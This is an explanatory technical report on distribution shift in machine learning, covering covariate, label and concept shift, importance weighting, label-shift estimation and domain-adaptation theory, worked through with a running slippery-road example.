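# Distribution shift in machine learning, and why it still causes failures in deployed systems

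## What is distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Such a model takes an input, such as a camera image or a loan application, and returns a prediction. Developers fit the rule that links the two to examples whose correct answers they already have. The rule can fit those examples well and still fail later, because the inputs have changed or because the examples never resembled the conditions in which the model is used. Spam filters, for example, receive kinds of spam that did not exist when their developers collected the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

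### What a test error measures

If x is an input and y is its correct answer, P(x, y) is the probability that the two occur together. Standard methods assume that every training example is an independent draw from P(x, y), and that the cases a system meets in use come from the same distribution. This is called the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) remarked in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that textbook techniques simply assume the training and deployment distributions are identical.

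Under that assumption a test score has an exact meaning. Let L(f(x), y) be the loss of a model f on one case, for instance 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The quantity that matters is the risk, the average loss over everything P(x, y) can produce:

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)]

Nobody can compute this, since nobody has all the cases. Developers average over n examples instead:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

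Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, picks the model that makes this average small on the training data. Developers then compute the same average on held-back examples and report it as the test error. If future cases come from the same distribution, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the future error rate, and its uncertainty shrinks as the number of held-back examples grows. With 10,000 held-back examples and a true error rate of 5.8%, the standard error is about 0.23 percentage points.

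None of this holds when the deployment distribution is different. The held-back examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples, so they share its peculiarities. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that some of its authors once advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, drinking and much else. Its test error would have been accurate only for a population of sick older men and healthy students.

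### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

The three standard types of distribution shift differ in which part of the data's distribution changes. In covariate shift, the frequency of each input, P(x), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(y|x), stays the same ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable). In label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x|y), stays the same. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer.

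A small example shows how differently these behave. A model predicts whether a road is slippery from one input, whether its surface looks dark or light. In the training data 10% of roads look dark. Of the dark roads 40% are slippery, and of the light ones 2%, so 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 5.8% of all roads are slippery. The model learns these two probabilities and predicts "slippery" whenever the probability is above one half. With these numbers it never does, and it is wrong on 5.8% of roads. That looks like a silly rule, but no other rule with the same input makes fewer mistakes. (A real car would count a missed patch of ice as far worse than needless braking, and so would use a lower threshold.)

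| | Training | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads that look dark | 10% | 50% | 10% | 18.9% |
| Dark roads that are slippery | 40% | 40% | 80% | 73% |
| Light roads that are slippery | 2% | 2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| All roads that are slippery | 5.8% | 21% | 9.8% | 20% |
| Error of the trained model | 5.8% | 21% | 9.8% | 20% |
| Lowest error possible with this input | 5.8% | 21% | 3.8% | 11.3% |

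In the covariate-shift column, half the roads look dark, perhaps after a week of rain. The error more than triples, so the old test score no longer applies, but both of the model's probabilities are still right and no other rule would do better. Amos Storkey argues in the opening chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues that a model with the right P(y|x) needs no correction when only the distribution of inputs changes. For example, a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the lung-cancer risk of someone with given habits. A model that is too simple to match P(y|x) over the whole range of inputs may still need correction. A straight line fitted to one part of a curve, for instance, may fit badly when the inputs move to another part. Much of the early work on covariate shift concerns models of this kind.

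Concept shift is harder to detect. Suppose ice forms, and 80% of dark surfaces are now slippery. Dark roads still make up 10% of the camera's images, so monitoring only the inputs would not reveal the change. Slippery roads have also become easier to predict. A rule that labels only dark surfaces slippery would be wrong on just 3.8% of roads, while the trained model is wrong on 9.8%. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog a cat, but the pictures stay the same. No method could detect that change from the pictures alone. Without some assumption about how the training and deployment distributions relate, learning a reliable classifier is impossible.

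In an example of label shift, slippery roads increase from 5.8% to 20% of all roads, while slippery and non-slippery roads each look the same as before. In the training data, 69% of slippery roads look dark (0.04/0.058), compared with 6.4% of the rest (0.06/0.942). The new share of dark roads is therefore 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.8 × 0.064, or about 18.9%. Roads that are both dark and slippery make up about 13.8% of all roads, so P(slippery|dark) rises from 0.4 to 0.138/0.189, or about 0.73.

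The choice between these assumptions matters in practice. Suppose a developer has no labels from the new conditions and sees only that dark roads have gone from 10% to 18.9%. If the developer assumes covariate shift, the old probabilities still hold and about 9.2% of roads should be slippery, but under label shift the figure is 20%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so the developer has to choose based on knowledge of how the data came about. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts problems by the direction of cause. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs determine the answer, as in their example of credit-card fraud, and label shift is when the answer produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Roads are closer to the second kind, since the water that makes a road slippery also darkens it. Moreno-Torres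 and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve when both factors change at once.

A shift does not necessarily cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the size of a shift does not determine how dangerous it is, and that a change confined to rare but consequential cases can matter even when average performance stays steady.

### Drift, support, domains and closed loops

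Often the distribution keeps changing rather than shifting once, which is called non-stationarity, or drift. A traffic camera's images slowly get worse as its lens wears. A shop's recommendation system keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas. Drift can also come from an opponent, as when spammers rewrite their messages because a filter is blocking them.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. Dark and light roads both occurred in training, and the covariate shift changed only how often each appeared. If snow turns some roads white, those roads are outside the support of the training distribution, and the model's output for them is an extrapolation from dark and light ones. Importance weights can't correct for this, because they work by weighting each training example by how much likelier it is in deployment, and the training data contain no white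 roads to weight.

A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a city or a camera. Storkey's chapter opens with a camera company that wants to sell its recognition software for use on other makers' cameras. Moving between domains can cause any of the three types of shift. For example, moving between parts of the United States can cause concept shift, because the right label for the same soft drink depends on where the speaker lives.

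In all these cases the world changes by itself and the model only predicts, but many systems also act. A system's policy is the rule, learned or written, that it uses to choose actions from what it observes. When those actions affect its later inputs, the system is in a closed loop, and it can cause distribution shift without any outside event. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants wear Oxfords and the shoes no longer predict repayment. A forecast used to send police patrols to high-crime districts has a similar problem. The patrols find more crime there, those findings enter the next round of training data, and the forecast for those districts goes up again.

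### Where the names came from

The oldest strand is from econometrics. Economists who wanted to know what wage a woman could earn had wages only for women with jobs, who were not a random sample. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (a 1977 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 1979), Heckman showed that a regression on such data mixes the relation the economist wants with the function that determines who gets into the sample. Having children affects whether a woman works, so it can appear to affect wages even where it has no causal effect on them. Heckman's remedy was to estimate each person's probability of entering the sample and add a term computed from it to the regression. Selection is a cause of shift rather than another type. It can produce covariate shift if entry into the data depends only on x, label shift if entry depends only on y, and any of the three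 types if entry depends on both.

Machine-learning researchers came to the problem by studying data that changes over time. In *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) illustrated "concept drift" with a fox that has to revise its idea of prey as a rabbit's coat changes with the seasons. Similarly, signs that used to predict rain may stop doing so after a volcanic eruption. Schlimmer and Granger's difficulty was that a single failed prediction could mean either that the rule had changed or that the case was just noise.

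The 2009 volume, which grew out of a workshop at the 2006 NIPS conference, brought these lines of research together. According to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, it was the first to use the term "dataset shift", which it applied to any difference in P(x, y) between training and use.

The review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues did not settle the vocabulary. Several of the definitions of covariate shift it collected hold P(y|x) constant, but Cieslak and Chawla, who also co-wrote the review, had defined it as a change in P(y|x). The review first defines label shift, which it calls "prior probability shift", with P(x|y) held constant, but its closing summary holds P(y|x) constant instead. That second version cannot be a separate type, because if P(y) changes while P(y|x) doesn't, P(x) must have changed, which is covariate shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement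 Learning and AI* (2025) contains the same error. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines label shift as unchanged inputs with changed labels, which is concept shift. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) use concept shift to include the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Webb, Lee and colleagues apply the term to any mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it has to handle.

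This report uses the three terms as defined with the two factorisations above. Label shift usually changes P(y|x) too, as the road example showed, so "concept shift" applies only when a change in how common each label is does not explain the change in P(y|x). Concept drift is concept shift that happens over time. "Test distribution" is ambiguous because many authors use it to mean the conditions of actual use, so this report uses "training distribution" and "deployment distribution".

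A known shift is a change in conditions that a system's makers had described, tested for or already met before the failure. Storkey uses the phrase more narrowly, for cases where the developer has a number for the new P(y). Correction is then easy, because the new figure replaces the old one. In the wider sense, icy roads in January are a known shift even if the makers don't know how often roads ice over or how the ice affects their model's errors.

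Very little of this was new even in 2009. Heckman wrote in 1977 that most competent analysts knew about selection bias, and that the accepted practice was to ignore it in the estimates and add a verbal caution. Storkey wrote that failures from ignoring shift "have been known for a long time." In 2026, *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* described deployed systems as routinely exposed to shift over time. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that correct answers often arrive late in deployment or never, and that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, reports that even these can make unacceptable errors under shift. In 2025 and 2026, driverless cars failed in conditions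 their makers already knew about. The puzzle is why a problem that researchers have named and studied for decades, and can in some forms correct with a line of arithmetic, still causes failures.

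## Can reweighting the training data correct for a shift?

If a shift changes only how often each kind of input occurs, a developer can estimate the new error rate by reweighting the old labelled data. The idea is older than machine learning. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) cites papers on sampling and simulation from 1952 and 1953.

### The identity behind importance weights

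Let p_train(x) and p_deploy(x) be the probabilities of an input x in training and in deployment, and let ℓ(x) be the model's average loss on that input. Under covariate shift ℓ(x) is the same in both places, because neither the model nor P(y|x) has changed. Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) then gives

E_deploy[L] = Σₓ p_deploy(x) ℓ(x) = Σₓ p_train(x) · [p_deploy(x)/p_train(x)] · ℓ(x) = E_train[w(x) L]

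where w(x) = p_deploy(x)/p_train(x) is the importance weight. The average of the weighted losses over the training data is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss in deployment. The formula divides by p_train(x), so the support of the training distribution must contain that of the deployment distribution, as Huang, Smola and colleagues note in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*.

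In the slippery-road example, dark roads went from 10% to 50% of all roads. A dark road therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a light one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Among 1,000 labelled training roads, the model misses 40 slippery dark ones and 18 slippery light ones. The weighted error is (40 × 5 + 18 × 0.56)/1,000, or 21%. This is the correct error rate for the new conditions, and the developer needed no labels from the new roads to calculate it.

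Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 100 dark roads now carry half of the total weight. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, n/E[w²]. Here E[w²] = 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 0.31 = 2.78, so 1,000 training examples give about as much precision as 360 examples from deployment. This rule of thumb ignores where the model makes its mistakes. The road model makes most of them on dark roads, which have the large weights, so the estimate of its error is even less precise than the rule suggests. The weighted error has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, about what 170 labelled deployment roads would give.

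The drawback of reweighting grows quickly as the training and deployment distributions overlap less. Throughout the table, half of the deployment roads are dark, and only the share of dark roads in the training data changes.

| Dark roads in training | Weight of a dark road | Weight of a light road | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.56 | 360 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.53 | 190 |
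| 1% | 50 | 0.51 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.50 | 4 |
| None | undefined | 0.50 | none |

At 0.1%, more than a third of samples of 1,000 roads would contain no dark roads. The weighted error would then be about 1%, although the true error is 21%. The only warning sign would be that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1.

The problem is much worse for real inputs because they have many features. Suppose an input has 20 independent, normally distributed features, and the mean of each shifts by half a standard deviation. No single feature has changed much, but E[w²] is e⁵, or about 148, so 1,000 reweighted examples are only about as useful as seven examples from the new distribution.

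### When weights change the model

A developer can also train on the weighted losses, which is called importance-weighted training. This doesn't change the road model, because every dark road gets the same weight, whether or not it is slippery. But a cruder model that has to give every road the same probability would set it to 5.8% with ordinary training and 21% with weighted training, and only the 21% is right on average in the new conditions.

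*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that, with enough data, the best weight is the ratio p_deploy(x)/p_train(x) if the model class cannot express the true relation (the model is "misspecified"). Uniform weights, which amount to ordinary training, are best if the model class does contain the true relation. For moderate sample sizes the best weights lie in between, and Shimodaira derived a criterion for choosing them.

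*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains why uniform weights work best when the model is well specified. Suppose the loss is −log P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the probability the model computes. At any single input x, the true probabilities have the lowest expected loss, so they also have the lowest average loss, however often each input occurs. Training and deployment data therefore lead to the same best model, and unequal weights only add noise to the estimate.

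Huang and colleagues illustrated the misspecified case with an example from Shimodaira. The true relation is the curve y = x³ − x plus noise, and the model is a straight line. Training inputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and deployment inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. With unlimited data, the best line has a slope of 0.5 for the training inputs and −0.73 for the deployment inputs. Ordinary training therefore gets the sign of the slope wrong, even though many training inputs lie in the same region as the deployment inputs. Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) likewise found that reweighting helped most, and most consistently, when the fitted model was simpler than the data suggested.

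*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) responds to the criticism that developers could skip the weights and use a model complex enough to fit the curve. A very complex model fitted to limited data has a large variance, so in practice a developer has to find a model that is complex enough but not too complex. Developers usually do this with cross-validation, but covariate shift biases cross-validation too.

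### Weighted cross-validation

In cross-validation, a developer splits the training data into parts, then for each part fits the model on the others and measures its error on the part left out. Under covariate shift, the resulting score estimates the error on the training distribution, but the developer needs the error on the deployment distribution. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by its importance weight. If one example is left out at a time, the expected score equals the expected deployment error of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof applies the identity above to the held-out example, and the result holds for any model and loss function.

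They used the score to decide how strongly to weight the training data. Full weights make the fitted model unstable, so they raised each weight to a power λ between 0 (ordinary training) and 1 (full weighting). They tested this by fitting a straight line to artificial data from a curve. Ordinary cross-validation chose values of λ that gave an average error of 0.356. Weighted cross-validation reduced it to 0.077, close to the 0.069 of the best possible choices.

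The same paper also reports a test on a naturally occurring shift. Brain signals change between recording sessions, which makes programs worse at detecting from them whether a person is preparing to move the left or the right hand. The best value of λ beat ordinary training on eight of 14 data sets from five people. The value that weighted cross-validation picked beat it on five, lost on one and tied on the rest. In the clearest case, errors fell from 22.5% to 17.5%, on a test set of only 30 samples. The gain is real but modest, and much smaller than on artificial data.

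### Estimating the weights

So far we have assumed that the weights are known, but in practice a developer has to estimate them from labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from deployment. Those inputs are available only once the new conditions have arrived or someone has gone out to sample them, so knowing that roads ice over in January is not enough to compute a weight.

Huang and colleagues warn against estimating p_train and p_deploy separately and dividing, because a small error in a small p_train(x) produces a huge weight. Their method, kernel mean matching, finds the weights directly. It describes each input by a large set of features and weights the training examples so that the average of every feature is as close as possible to its average in deployment. In the road example, with darkness as the only feature, dark roads must make up 50% of the weighted training data, which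 gives weights of 5 and 0.56. An upper limit on the weights keeps single examples from dominating. In their tests the method always improved on unweighted training and was the most accurate of the methods they compared in 13 of 23 experiments. But they also proved a bound that loosens as the largest weight grows, so very different distributions need very large samples.

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, build the weight function w(x) as a sum of bumps centred on deployment inputs. Multiplying w(x) by p_train(x) gives an estimate of p_deploy(x), and the method fits w(x) to make that estimate as close as possible to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In practice, it maximises the average of log w(x) over the deployment inputs while keeping the average weight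 over the training inputs at 1. The width of the bumps matters a great deal, and a developer can choose it by checking the fit on held-out deployment inputs.

A third approach trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart and weights each training example by the odds that it comes from deployment. A mixture of 1,000 training roads and 1,000 deployment roads contains 600 dark ones, 500 of them from deployment, so a dark road's odds are 500 to 100 and its weight is 5. A light road's odds are 500 to 900, which gives a weight of 0.56. (If the samples differ in size, the developer multiplies the odds by the size of the training sample divided by that of the deployment sample.) The weights are exact when the classifier's probabilities are exact, but Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, argue that nothing guarantees exact probabilities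 from a fitted classifier.

Sugiyama and colleagues compared these approaches on nine benchmark data sets, with 100 training examples each. With the average error of unweighted training set to 1.00, their own procedure had an error of 0.94. The classifier had 1.06 and separate density estimation 1.07, both worse than no correction. Kernel mean matching ranged from 0.98 to 1.20, depending on a setting that users had no reliable way to choose. The researchers created the shifts themselves by picking test examples according to one input feature. This guaranteed covariate shift, and the supports overlapped, but the best method still reduced the average error by only 6%.

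### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, P(y|x) changes, so weights that depend only on x don't correct for the shift. Swapping x and y in the same derivation gives the weight w(y) = p_deploy(y)/p_train(y), which is one number for each possible label.

If the developer knows how common each answer has become, they can correct the model without retraining it. They multiply its probability for each answer by that answer's weight, which is its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. When slippery roads go from 5.8% to 20% of all roads, the weights are 0.2/0.058 = 3.45 for slippery and 0.8/0.942 = 0.85 for the rest. For a dark road, 0.4 × 3.45 = 1.38 and 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, so the probability of "slippery" rises from 40% to 1.38/1.89, or 73%. The model now labels dark roads slippery, and its error falls from 20% to 11.3%, the lowest possible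 with this input.

Usually nobody knows the new frequencies. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a way to estimate them, which *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes as maximum likelihood with the model's outputs used in place of the true probabilities. The procedure starts from the old frequencies and averages the model's probabilities over the unlabelled deployment inputs to get a new estimate. The developer corrects the model's probabilities for that estimate, averages again, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In the road example, where 18.9% of roads now look dark, the first round estimates that 9.2% are slippery, the same as the covariate-shift estimate. The next two rounds give 12.5% and 15.1%, and the estimates settle at 20%.

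This relies on the model's probabilities being accurate. Lipton and colleagues need only its final decisions, and treat the model as an instrument with measurable error rates. Their example is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In training 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for months the model flags about 0.1%. In January it flags 5%. If the disease still looks the same on an X-ray, the model still catches the same share of true cases and raises false alarms at the same rate. Suppose those rates are 80% and 0.02% (invented figures that fit the training data). The true share q of patients with pneumonia then satisfies

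0.05 = 0.8 q + 0.0002 (1 − q)

which gives q = 6.2%, somewhat more than the model flags. With k possible answers there are k such equations. Their coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true answer, and the developer solves them for the k unknown frequencies. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

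The equations have a unique solution only if the model responds differently to different classes. The original road model never outputs "slippery", so its decisions can't be used to estimate how many roads are slippery. Using its probabilities instead solves the problem in this case. If a model barely distinguishes two classes, the solution is still unique, but small sampling errors cause large errors in the estimated frequencies. The estimate for a rare class can even be negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero. They also recommend testing for a shift first, because correcting for one that hasn't happened can make the model worse.

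Experiments by Lipton and colleagues on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects gave accurate estimates and better predictions. Here too, they produced the shift by resampling the classes, so the label-shift assumption was true by design. In a real clinic, the X-ray machine or the mix of patients may change along with how common the disease is. Lipton and colleagues point out that neither the label-shift nor the covariate-shift assumption holds when an unobserved factor affects both x and y, though label shift may still be a fair approximation.

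### Do weights still matter for large networks?

Most of this theory concerns small models that can't fit every training example, so the weights determine which examples they get wrong. A large neural network can fit them all, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift. Byrd and Lipton tested this case by training a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 for the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values (78%).

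The explanation builds on earlier proofs for linear networks. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training mainly scales up its outputs, and the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss. The boundary ends up as far from those examples as possible, so its location depends on their positions, not their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

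Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored part of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. But the strength of the correction then depends on settings unrelated to the shift. Removing examples of one class from the training set, instead of down-weighting them, did change the network's predictions. Stopping training early also preserves some of the effect, and many developers already do this. The language model in the study took over 100 passes through the training data for its predictions to settle under the more extreme weights, whereas developers typically fine-tune it for three or four. The weights' loss of effect is therefore a serious problem for networks trained to convergence and a smaller one for ordinary fine-tuning. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also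 notes that weights can still affect how well a network generalises after a finite number of training steps.

If the network contains the true relation, losing the weights may do no harm. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened Shimodaira's result, which had compared ordinary training only with weighted versions of itself and only in the limit of unlimited data. They proved that for a well-specified model with a fixed set of parameters, and a large enough but finite sample, no algorithm of any kind beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The excess loss in deployment is proportional to

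Tr(I_deploy · I_train⁻¹)/n

where I_train and I_deploy measure how much information one example from each distribution carries about the parameters. For the road model, with its two probabilities, the trace is the sum of the two weights, 5.56, compared with 2 if nothing had shifted. By this measure 1,000 training examples are again worth about 360 from deployment, even though no one has weighted anything. The loss comes from the shortage of dark roads, and a better algorithm cannot make up for it. If the training data had no dark roads, I_train would have no inverse and the guarantee would disappear.

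Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are expressive enough to count as approximately well specified, but how far this is true is the main point of disagreement. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues observe that most results against weighting assume a well-specified model, and that flexible models can be misspecified too. For example, a model restricted to smooth functions cannot match tyre grip that drops abruptly at freezing point. They proved that in kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that covers many kinds of model, unweighted training converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, while weighted training converges to the best one for the deployment inputs. These two approximations get closer as the model becomes more flexible, which fits the finding that large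 networks cope better with covariate shift. They also showed that capping the largest weights can speed up learning.

A result from July 2026 supports weighting in one respect. Kengne and Ockegna (2026), in *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift*, studied deep networks that predict a number, with a penalty that keeps most of their parameters at zero. If the importance weights have an upper limit, weighted and unweighted training both learn at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. If the weights can be arbitrarily large but their moments (the averages of w, w², w³ and so on) are all finite, weighted training with capped weights keeps that rate, while unweighted training has no such guarantee. The theorem also covers data in which successive observations depend on each other, as they do in most recordings over time, and weights that the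 developer has to estimate with a second network. The result is compatible with those of Byrd and Lipton, who studied classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, and of Ge and colleagues, who studied models with a fixed number of parameters. Data from one region can reveal the relation in another for Ge and colleagues' models, whereas a network that has to learn an arbitrary smooth function needs examples close to the inputs it will receive.

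## What can be guaranteed without labels from the new conditions?

Reweighting relies on either P(y|x) or P(x|y) staying the same, which a developer can't check without labels from the new conditions. A separate line of theory, which began in 2006, concerns what a developer can still prove about the deployment error without that assumption, using labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs.

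### The adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered problems such as a spam filter that learns from a large collection of users' email and then has to work for a new user. They proved that every model h in the class the developer is choosing from satisfies

ε_deploy(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½d + λ*

where ε_train(h) and ε_deploy(h) are the model's error rates under the training and deployment distributions. The distance d compares the inputs. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of training inputs and some share of deployment inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between those shares. The last term, λ*, is the best joint error: the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single model in the class achieves.

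To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest joint error. Wherever h is wrong in deployment, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the error of h is at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher in deployment than in training. In training, the two models disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

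A developer can estimate d without labels by using a classifier that tells the two domains apart, like the one used to estimate importance weights. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of an even mixture of examples from the two domains, d is about 2(1 − 2e). This is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it separates the domains perfectly. When dark roads go from 10% to 50% of the examples, the best classifier labels every dark road "new" and every other road "old". It is wrong 30% of the time, so d is 0.8.

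The table applies the bound to the three shifts in the road example. The class contains four rules, which label as slippery all roads, no roads, only dark roads, or only light roads.

| | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Half the distance, ½d | 40% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Best joint error, λ* | 26.8% | 11.6% | 19.1% |
| Bound on deployment error | 72.6% | 17.4% | 33.8% |
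| Actual deployment error | 21% | 9.8% | 20% |

The bound holds in all three cases, but a developer without deployment labels can fill in only the first two rows. Those rows add up to 5.8% under concept shift and 14.7% under label shift, both less than the actual error. Under covariate shift they add up to 45.8%, more than twice the actual error.

Estimating d from samples adds another term, which grows with the flexibility of the model class. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain, that term is 0.57 at 95% confidence even for a simple class with a VC dimension of 10, meaning that it can label at most 10 points in every possible way. The bound is therefore rarely useful as a number, but it shows what the deployment error depends on.

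The difficult term is λ*, which *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes as intractable in practice because computing it requires deployment labels. Ben-David and colleagues expected it to be small in the problems they had in mind, since email users mostly agree on what spam is. If the new user labels a few messages, the developer can minimise a weighted average of the errors on old and new email, and d and λ* matter less as the weight on the new email grows.

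### Impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no algorithm can succeed in general unless d and λ* are both small, even under covariate shift. If both are small, ordinary training is enough. If only one is small, then for any algorithm and any amount of data there is a case of covariate shift in which, with probability at least one half, the deployment error is at least 50%.

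Their example with a small distance divides the line from 0 to 1 into many tiny steps. Training inputs lie on the odd-numbered steps and all have the answer 0, while deployment inputs lie on the even-numbered steps and all have the answer 1. The models are thresholds, which give one answer below a cut-off and the other above it. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost the same share of the odd steps as of the even steps, so the distance d is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both domains and so none can have a different answer in each. Yet the threshold that fits the training data perfectly is wrong on almost every deployment input.

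The problem remains even when the supports overlap, as importance weighting requires. Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving every missing input a tiny probability restores the overlap and changes nothing else. A sample of realistic size would still contain almost none of those inputs, much like the road samples in which only 0.1% of roads are dark.

They also give two cases, one where reweighting is the right choice and one where it is the wrong choice. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct answer is 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. Deployment inputs all lie above 0.9. The threshold with the lowest training error predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it is wrong on training inputs above 0.9. If the answers above 0.9 are still 1 in deployment, ordinary training gets every deployment input wrong and reweighting gets every one right.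 If those answers have changed to 0, the results are reversed. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart, because the labelled training data and the unlabelled deployment inputs are identical in both.

These are worst-case results, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that adaptation often works in practice. The theorems allow the relation between input and answer to be as jagged as in the example of the odd and even steps. Ge and colleagues could prove a guarantee for covariate shift because they assumed that this relation has a known form and a fixed number of parameters.

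### Making the domains look alike

The bound also led to a training method. The distance d depends on how a model represents its inputs, so a developer can try to reduce it by learning features that look the same in both domains. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) does this using a network with three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses the labelled training data to learn to predict the answer from those numbers. A domain classifier learns to predict from the same numbers which domain the input came from, which needs no labelled answers. Training adjusts the feature extractor to lower the label predictor's loss and raise the domain classifier's loss.

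*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), an earlier version of the work, explains how one extra layer achieves this. The layer sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier and passes the features forward unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradient, which determines how each parameter changes, by a negative number. The same training step therefore improves the domain classifier's ability to tell the domains apart and changes the features to make that harder.

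This method minimises the two terms that a developer can measure, but it can also increase λ*. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Training inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the answer is 1 in the upper half of that interval. Deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the answer is 1 in the lower half. The rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is right everywhere, so λ* is 0. A feature extractor that adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one spreads both domains evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so d is 0. But the answer is now 1 in the upper half for training and in the lower half for deployment. Any answer at a given point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier's two error rates always sum to 1. A classifier with no training errors therefore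 gets every deployment input wrong, even though both measurable terms are zero.

Matching the features also causes errors when the frequencies of the answers differ between domains. In the label-shift example, slippery roads rise from 5.8% to 20% of roads. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them labels the same share of roads slippery in both, so its error rates in the two domains must sum to at least 14.2%. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers imperfectly matched features, but it is weaker here, at 1.7%.

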